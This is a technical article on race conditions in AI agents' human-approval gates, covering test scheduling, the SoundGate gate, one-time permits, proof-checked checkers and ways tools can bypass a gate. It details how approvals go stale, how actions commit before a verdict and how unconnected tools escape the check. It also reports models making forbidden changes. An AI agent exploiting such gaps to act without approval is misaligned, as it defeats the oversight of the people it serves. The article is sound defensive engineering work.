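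Letting an agent take the rules for a safety check from the documentation is risky. LangChain documents that a function starts again after an approval, so the agent might accept a second refund as correct behaviour. It might also exclude double clicks as misuse, although reviewers do click twice. A person should therefore write the conditions, such as Once and Deny, and let the agent write the stand-ins and scripts. Mutation testing then shows whether the harness can detect faults.

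The harnesses in *Pre-QED* vary the sequence of calls but not the order of concurrent tasks. They are encouraging evidence that agents can do the tedious part of the work, but they don't show that agents can write a good race test unaided.

### How to divide the work for a scaffold

Exhaustive search suits the approval gate, because the gate is small and a single missed interleaving can let a forbidden refund through. A test with an agent task, a monitor task and a cancellation, each with four steps, has 34,650 interleavings. At 50 milliseconds per run, testing all of them takes 29 minutes, even without partial-order reduction. Adding a fourth four-step task raises the number to 63 million and the time to more than a month. Several small tests are therefore better than one large one. For example, one test could cover two clicks on "Approve", and another could cover a restart just after the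 refund commits.

The agent loop has too many steps for this, since it includes model replies, retries and parallel tool calls. Random schedules generated by partial-order sampling, a random walk and PCT at several depths are a better fit. The scripted model's plan should also vary from run to run. At 50 milliseconds per run, one machine can complete 576,000 runs in eight hours. If the mix of schedulers and scripts stays the same and none of the runs fail, the failure rate for that mix is below about one in 192,000.

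Testing the deployed system requires simulation, which can restart the monitor or delay a verdict at a chosen moment. Simulation usually takes the most work to build, so a team can begin with those two faults and add others later. A language model is most useful once the random search has stopped finding new failures. It can suggest specific orders of events to try, and any order that breaks a condition becomes a permanent test.

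A team with only a day should start with a random walk on the agent loop, using scripted replies and a log of commits. This is the easiest scheduler to write, and the work carries over to the other methods. In the refund harness shown earlier, for example, changing only the `choose` function turns a random search into an exhaustive one for a given monitor delay.

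## How are these races repaired, and how is a repair tested?

A sound repair has to make the harmful orderings of events impossible, however fast or slow the monitor is. Developers can either make actions wait for the monitor's decision or check each action as it commits, and both approaches have drawbacks.

### Three outcomes for parallel actions

Khan sets out the options in an argument with two assumptions. The branches of one step can run in parallel and commit their effects independently. An approval gate pauses only its own branch, and nobody can answer it until the step returns control to the program that started it. If a gated action then shares a step with another branch that has an effect, at least one of these must be true:

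- All branches with effects wait for the decision, so they no longer run in parallel.
- Some effect commits during the pause.
- Every effect needs a verdict at its commit point, from a component outside the step's own schedule.

The proof has three cases, depending on what forces the other branch to commit after the decision. If nothing does, that branch's effect commits during the pause. If the step's schedule does, the branches wait. If another component does, it must be checking effects as they commit.

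This proof has two gaps. First, a branch that nothing holds back may still happen to commit late, just as three of the ten refund orders block the refund only because the denial arrives in time. The proof therefore shows that such a design allows early effects, not that every run has one. Second, the proof assumes that a schedule holds back either all effects or none, but OpenAI's SDK holds back the tool calls that need a decision and runs the others from the same reply.

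Khan presents the argument as a description of the possible designs, not as an impossibility theorem, and it is useful for that purpose. Strands Agents' option to pause a whole batch of tool calls is an example of waiting, which none of the six audited frameworks does. A framework could also build in the check at the commit point, but Khan put it in a separate program, SoundGate, so that developers can add it without waiting for each framework to change.

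### The refund example with a gate

Even when the code reads the stop flag and pays in one step, the verdict comes after the payment in three of the six possible orders. The code pays without waiting for the verdict because it treats the absence of a denial as permission. A gate instead releases the refund only if it has an approval.

In the table, g is the single step that replaces a2 and a3. In the middle column, g reads the flag and pays. In the last column, g calls the gate, which releases, refuses or holds the refund.

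| Orders | Flag and payment in one step | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| m1 m2 a1 g, m1 a1 m2 g, a1 m1 m2 g | Blocked | Refused at g |
| m1 a1 g m2, a1 m1 g m2, a1 g m1 m2 | Late verdict | Held at g, refused at m2 |

Making the step indivisible prevents ignored verdicts, and holding the refund prevents late ones. If the monitor allows the refund, the gate releases it at g in the first row and at m2 in the second. A test of this repair therefore needs only twelve runs. The six with a denial should produce no refunds, and the six with an approval should produce exactly one each.

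### Why checking again is not enough

A common repair for stale approvals is to check again just before acting. This shortens the time between the check and the action but doesn't eliminate it. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested several kinds of check with one service that stored approvals and another that stored support tickets. For each case, five language models each prepared a change to a ticket three times. The test then withdrew the approval without changing the ticket.

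| Check | Approval withdrawn before the check | Approval withdrawn after the check |
|---|---|---|
| None | Change goes through | Change goes through |
| Ticket's version only | Change goes through | Change goes through |
| The program asks both services again | Refused | Change goes through |
| A later stage checks again, separately from the change | Refused | Change goes through |
| One-time permit, used up as part of the change | Refused | Refused |

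Each case gave the same result in all 15 runs. In the last row, the approval service issues a permit that expires and names the exact change. The ticket service uses up the permit in the same database transaction that changes the ticket, so no other event can come between the two. But an issued permit stays valid until it expires, even if someone then withdraws the approval. In these runs, the withdrawal always came before the permit.

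A developer can't put a check inside a payment company's database, so SoundGate releases the refund before the tool sends the payment request. A denial can't arrive between these two steps, because the gate accepts no further decision on an action it has released, but the user can still press Stop. If they do, the refund still goes out and breaks the condition Stop. A test of the gate should pause the tool between the release and the payment request.

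### What the gate has to remember

SoundGate keeps four records: cancelled runs, released actions, rejected actions, and actions that are waiting for a decision. In slightly simplified form, it handles each request like this:

```python
def submit(run, key, needs_approval):
    action = (run, key)
    if run in cancelled:    return "refuse"
    if action in released:  return "refuse"    # duplicate
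    if action in rejected:  return "refuse"
    if action in pending:   return "hold"
    if needs_approval:
        pending.add(action)
        return "hold"
    released.add(action)
    return "release"
```

A reviewer's decision moves a waiting action to the released or the rejected list. A lock makes each request or decision atomic by letting only one run at a time.

A rejection is permanent, so a function that restarts and repeats its request is rejected again. A worker thread may survive a cancellation and keep computing, but the check for cancelled runs acts as a fence and rejects its request for a release. When a run ends normally, the gate deletes the run's details and keeps only a record that the run has closed. This saves memory and still stops late requests.

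Only the submitted action waits for review. Other branches can keep reading data, so the agent may plan with information that is out of date by the time the reviewer decides.

### Recognizing a repeated action

The gate can refuse a duplicate only if both requests have the same idempotency key, a name that stays the same when the scaffold repeats an action. Khan describes three sources of keys:

| Source of the key | What happens when the scaffold repeats the call | Main weakness |
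|---|---|---|
| Developer's name for the action, such as `refund:order-17` | Same key | The gate refuses a legitimate second refund for the order |
| Hash (a short fingerprint) of the arguments | Same key if the arguments match exactly | A reworded note to the customer changes the key |
| Identifier from the framework | Depends on the framework | A new identifier allows a second refund |

If each attempt gets a new key, a customer can pay twice for one order even though the gate's records show no action released twice. Khan's claim that mistakes with keys never cause the gate to release the same action twice is then true only of those records, so a test should count payments per order.

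SoundGate also treats the same key in two runs as two actions. An earlier design without this rule let a rejection in one run block an unrelated run. But with the rule, two complaints about order 17, handled in separate runs, can each lead to a refund. The developer can prevent this by sending the payment service a key that is the same in both runs, if the service supports such keys.

### What exactly did the reviewer approve?

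A key such as `refund:order-17` doesn't include the amount, so SoundGate releases the refund even if the amount changes after approval. The condition Match therefore needs a separate safeguard.

Santos-Grueiro reviewed 17 repaired vulnerabilities, across three agent products, in which an approval did not cover the action that followed. In five of them, something changed after the approval, such as the contents of an approved script. In the other twelve, nothing changed, but the product ran something the approval had never covered, such as arguments that the approval screen didn't show. Comparing the approved action with the executed one would reveal those twelve, but trying more interleavings would not.

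*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) reports that LangGraph and Agno resume a saved run with whatever arguments it contains at that point, while AutoGen runs exactly the code that the reviewer approved. For five entries in the paper's comparison of agent software, restoring an earlier saved state and resuming from it carries out an approved action twice. Only the saved state records that an approval has been used, so restoring an older copy makes the approval valid again. The record of used approvals therefore has to be kept outside the run.

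*LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that ties each approval to the action, its arguments, the resource, the details shown to the user, and a fingerprint of the state that the permission depends on. An approval can be used only once and becomes invalid if any of these change. The checker is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Sankar and colleagues proved that it allows only calls that satisfy the written policy.

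In tests on customer-service tasks, five small and medium-sized models made at least 33 forbidden changes without the checker and none with it. The zero follows from the design, since the checker both defines which calls are forbidden and decides which calls run. The proof doesn't cover how a conversation becomes an approval. A language model simulated the confirmation screen in these tests, and it sometimes recorded approvals incorrectly.

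The checker reads the state before the tool runs, so another program can still change the account between that reading and the payment, as in the tests with support tickets. Tying an approval to a version therefore works fully only if the service that carries out the action also checks the version.

An approved action can also have side effects that nobody requested. *Beyond Approved Actions* gives the example of a database that automatically adds a notification when an invoice changes to "paid". The paper's system, EffectMatch, makes the change in an open transaction, compares all the resulting changes with the approved ones, and undoes everything if they differ. On twelve business tasks, it accepted every correct run and rejected the mismatch in all 39 combinations of task and fault. A database transaction can be undone this way, but a sent email can't.

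### When no clear answer comes

A gate that fails open brings the original flaw back whenever it crashes. Khan tested SoundGate by never starting it, killing it mid-session, and restarting it. Without a running gate, the tool did nothing. After the restart, the gate still blocked a repeat of an action it had released before the crash, because it saves each release to disk before it responds.

The gate is designed not to save actions that are waiting for a decision. If it loses one, the scaffold has to submit the action again, which is inconvenient but safe.

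Missing data can make a check fail open in a less obvious way. Suppose a rule allows a refund if the shop has not already refunded the order. If the order's record is unreadable, "already refunded" may evaluate to false, and the rule allows the refund. Sankar and colleagues' checker keeps errors separate from false answers and denies the call if any relevant part of the rule produces an error.

A lost reply from the payment service is harder to handle because the refund may or may not have gone out. Before the checker runs the tool, it records that it is about to do so. If the result is unknown, it keeps that record and doesn't retry. EffectMatch uses up the approval just before it acts, and *Agenra* (2026) describes a permit that the system uses up even if the tool fails. All three designs rule out paying a refund twice, at the risk of not paying an approved one. After a lost reply, somebody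 has to find out whether the refund went out and perhaps approve it again.

If a reviewer never answers, the action waits forever. Khan tested a watchdog that rejects a waiting action after half a second. An approval that arrived after the timeout had no effect. The outcome therefore depends on whether the timeout or the reviewer's click comes first, but in neither case does the action run without approval.

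### What the repair costs

The gate's delay is negligible compared with the time a person takes to decide whether to approve an action. Khan ran 20 customer-service tasks with SoundGate and 20 without, approving every action immediately. The gate released all 20 changes the agent requested and added a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each, while a typical task took about 37 seconds. Saving each release to disk raises the delay to roughly 7 to 11 milliseconds, and copying each release to other machines with a 10-millisecond round trip raises it to about 21 milliseconds.

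Refused work is a bigger drawback. Santos-Grueiro had sixteen workers try to change the same record at once, each with an approval for the current version. Only one succeeded each time, because its change made the other approvals out of date. All five models also caused this problem by requesting two changes to one ticket in the same reply. The first change advanced the ticket's version, so the protected service refused the second. Because approvals were tied to the whole record, even a change to an irrelevant field led to refusals.

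How the scaffold reports a refusal also affects how many tasks agents complete. In Sankar and colleagues' tests, agents completed 72.7% of tasks without the checker, 68.9% when it only refused, and 70.9% when it also explained why. The difference between 70.9% and 72.7% could be due to chance.

A gate cannot recall a payment that has already been sent. Some payments happen in two stages: the shop first reserves the money and later collects it. The gate can check each stage separately, but if the reviewer approves the reservation and rejects the collection, the customer's money stays on hold until somebody cancels the reservation. A developer should require approval at the stage that nobody can undo.

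### Would a durable workflow engine be enough?

Some developers might prefer to move the agent to a durable execution engine, which saves the result of each finished activity so a workflow can continue after a crash. Khan ran the same four kinds of test on Temporal, a widely known engine.

| Test | Result on Temporal |
|---|---|
| Action before an approval, then a restart | Happens once |
| Action parallel to a pending approval | Happens during the pause |
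| Cancellation while a tool runs | Stops only if the tool regularly reports that it is still working |
| Deadline passes while a tool runs | Action still happens |

Temporal passed the first test because it rebuilds the workflow from its saved history and reuses the recorded result instead of running the activity again. Khan had switched off automatic retries, so the test doesn't cover a crash that happens after a payment succeeds but before Temporal records it.

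Saving results does not delay an action in another branch. Temporal's documentation doesn't suggest that it would, so Khan doesn't count this as a broken promise. Adding SoundGate took about 20 lines of code and made the parallel action wait for the decision. The action did not happen after a rejection. A team that already uses Temporal therefore still needs a check at the commit point.

### How Khan tested SoundGate

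A gate is itself a concurrent program, and Khan found two faults in SoundGate that the ordinary tests had missed. Random sequences of requests, decisions and cancellations exposed a double release:

1. The scaffold submits a refund that needs approval, and the gate holds it.
2. The scaffold submits the same refund again, this time marked as not needing approval, and the gate releases it.
3. The first request is still on the waiting list. The reviewer approves it, and the gate releases the refund again.

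The repair is a rule that an action already waiting for a decision keeps waiting, whatever the new request contains. Khan's printed summary of the rules omits this one, so developers who copy the summary would reintroduce the fault.

Model checking found the second fault. Khan described the gate's rules in TLA+, a language for specifying concurrent systems, and a tool explored every state the rules allow. A late rejection could put an already released action on the rejected list as well. No extra refund went out, but the record would have shown a refund as blocked when the customer already had the money. The gate now ignores any decision about an action it has released.

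After these repairs, the search found no violations:

| Runs | Keys per run | States |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 729 |
| 3 | 3 | 804,357 |
| 4 | 3 | 74,805,201 |

The largest search took about 29 minutes. The counts fit a simple formula. With r runs and k keys in each, there are

(4^k + 3^k + 2)^r

states. In an active run, each action is new, waiting, released or rejected, which gives 4^k combinations. Cancelling the run removes the waiting actions and leaves 3^k. A closed run has only two states, depending on whether someone also cancelled it. Three keys give 64 + 27 + 2 = 93 states per run, and 93^4 is 74,805,201. Since the total is a plain product, no run restricts what another can do. The larger searches therefore mainly confirm that runs don't interfere, which matters because an earlier design had that fault. Khan also proved, with a computer checking each step, that the rules remain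 safe for any number of runs and keys.

These results apply to a description of the gate, not to the Rust program that runs. To compare the two, Khan sent both the same 12 million random operations in 200,000 sequences and found no differences. For two runs with two keys each, the comparison covered all 20 possible operations from each of the 729 states.

Khan uses the 12 million operations to derive a limit of about one disagreement in four million. The number of sequences is a safer basis, because operations within a sequence aren't independent. It gives a limit of about one disagreeing sequence in 67,000, which applies only to sequences like those in the test.

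Khan then tested the deployed Rust code with Loom, which tries every relevant thread order, and found no failures. In one test, two reviewers decided on the same action at the same time, and the gate released the action at most once. In another, a late request arrived during a cancellation, and the gate always refused the request.

Khan planted five faults in the gate to see whether the tests would detect them. The comparison over all 729 states detected four. The fifth fault weakened the check for a cancelled run that the gate makes when it carries out a decision on a waiting action. If each operation finishes before the next begins, a cancellation always removes the waiting action first, so the weakened check never runs. According to Khan, the check runs only when a decision and a cancellation overlap, and only Loom detected the fault.

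That explanation is hard to reconcile with the rest of the design. If a lock makes each operation indivisible, overlapping operations have the same outcome as running them one after another in some order, and the comparison had already covered every such order. The result supports testing the real concurrent code, but another developer should rerun this case before anyone draws further conclusions from it.

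### Does every action go through the gate?

None of these proofs shows that the agent's actions reach the gate. If a developer forgets to connect one tool to the gate, that tool can issue refunds while every test of the gate passes. Santos-Grueiro's proofs, also checked in Lean, depend on the same condition and include a counterexample in which a write bypasses the protected service and commits without permission.

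The connecting code is short, 22 lines in Python and 42 in JavaScript, and it required no changes to the frameworks. Finding every place that needs it is hard. Khan provides a program that searches the code for unprotected calls, but it misses calls that the software constructs while running and calls inside third-party libraries. Models can also invent tool names, as Llama did in 117 of 1,000 runs. If the scaffold passes unknown names to a general-purpose handler, that handler needs the gate too.

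A stronger safeguard is to let the operating system block everything except the connection to the gate. A forgotten tool then causes a visible error instead of an unapproved refund. Khan tested this on Linux with five frameworks, and the system refused the unprotected network connections. Further restrictions blocked three other routes, including writing to files.

In those confined tests, a released action was only an entry in a log. A real refund has to reach the payment service, so the component that sends it must run outside the restricted process and accept only released actions.

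The proofs also don't cover the compiler, the operating system or the reviewer's honesty. SoundGate can require a secret code with each decision, which stops other programs from forging an approval unless someone steals the code.

A developer can test for forgotten tools by comparing the gate's log with the log of the stand-in payment service after every simulated run. Each payment should match exactly one release by the gate. A payment without a release means that some tool can bypass the gate. This check can't rule out other bypasses, because it covers only the tools and routes that the test runs used.
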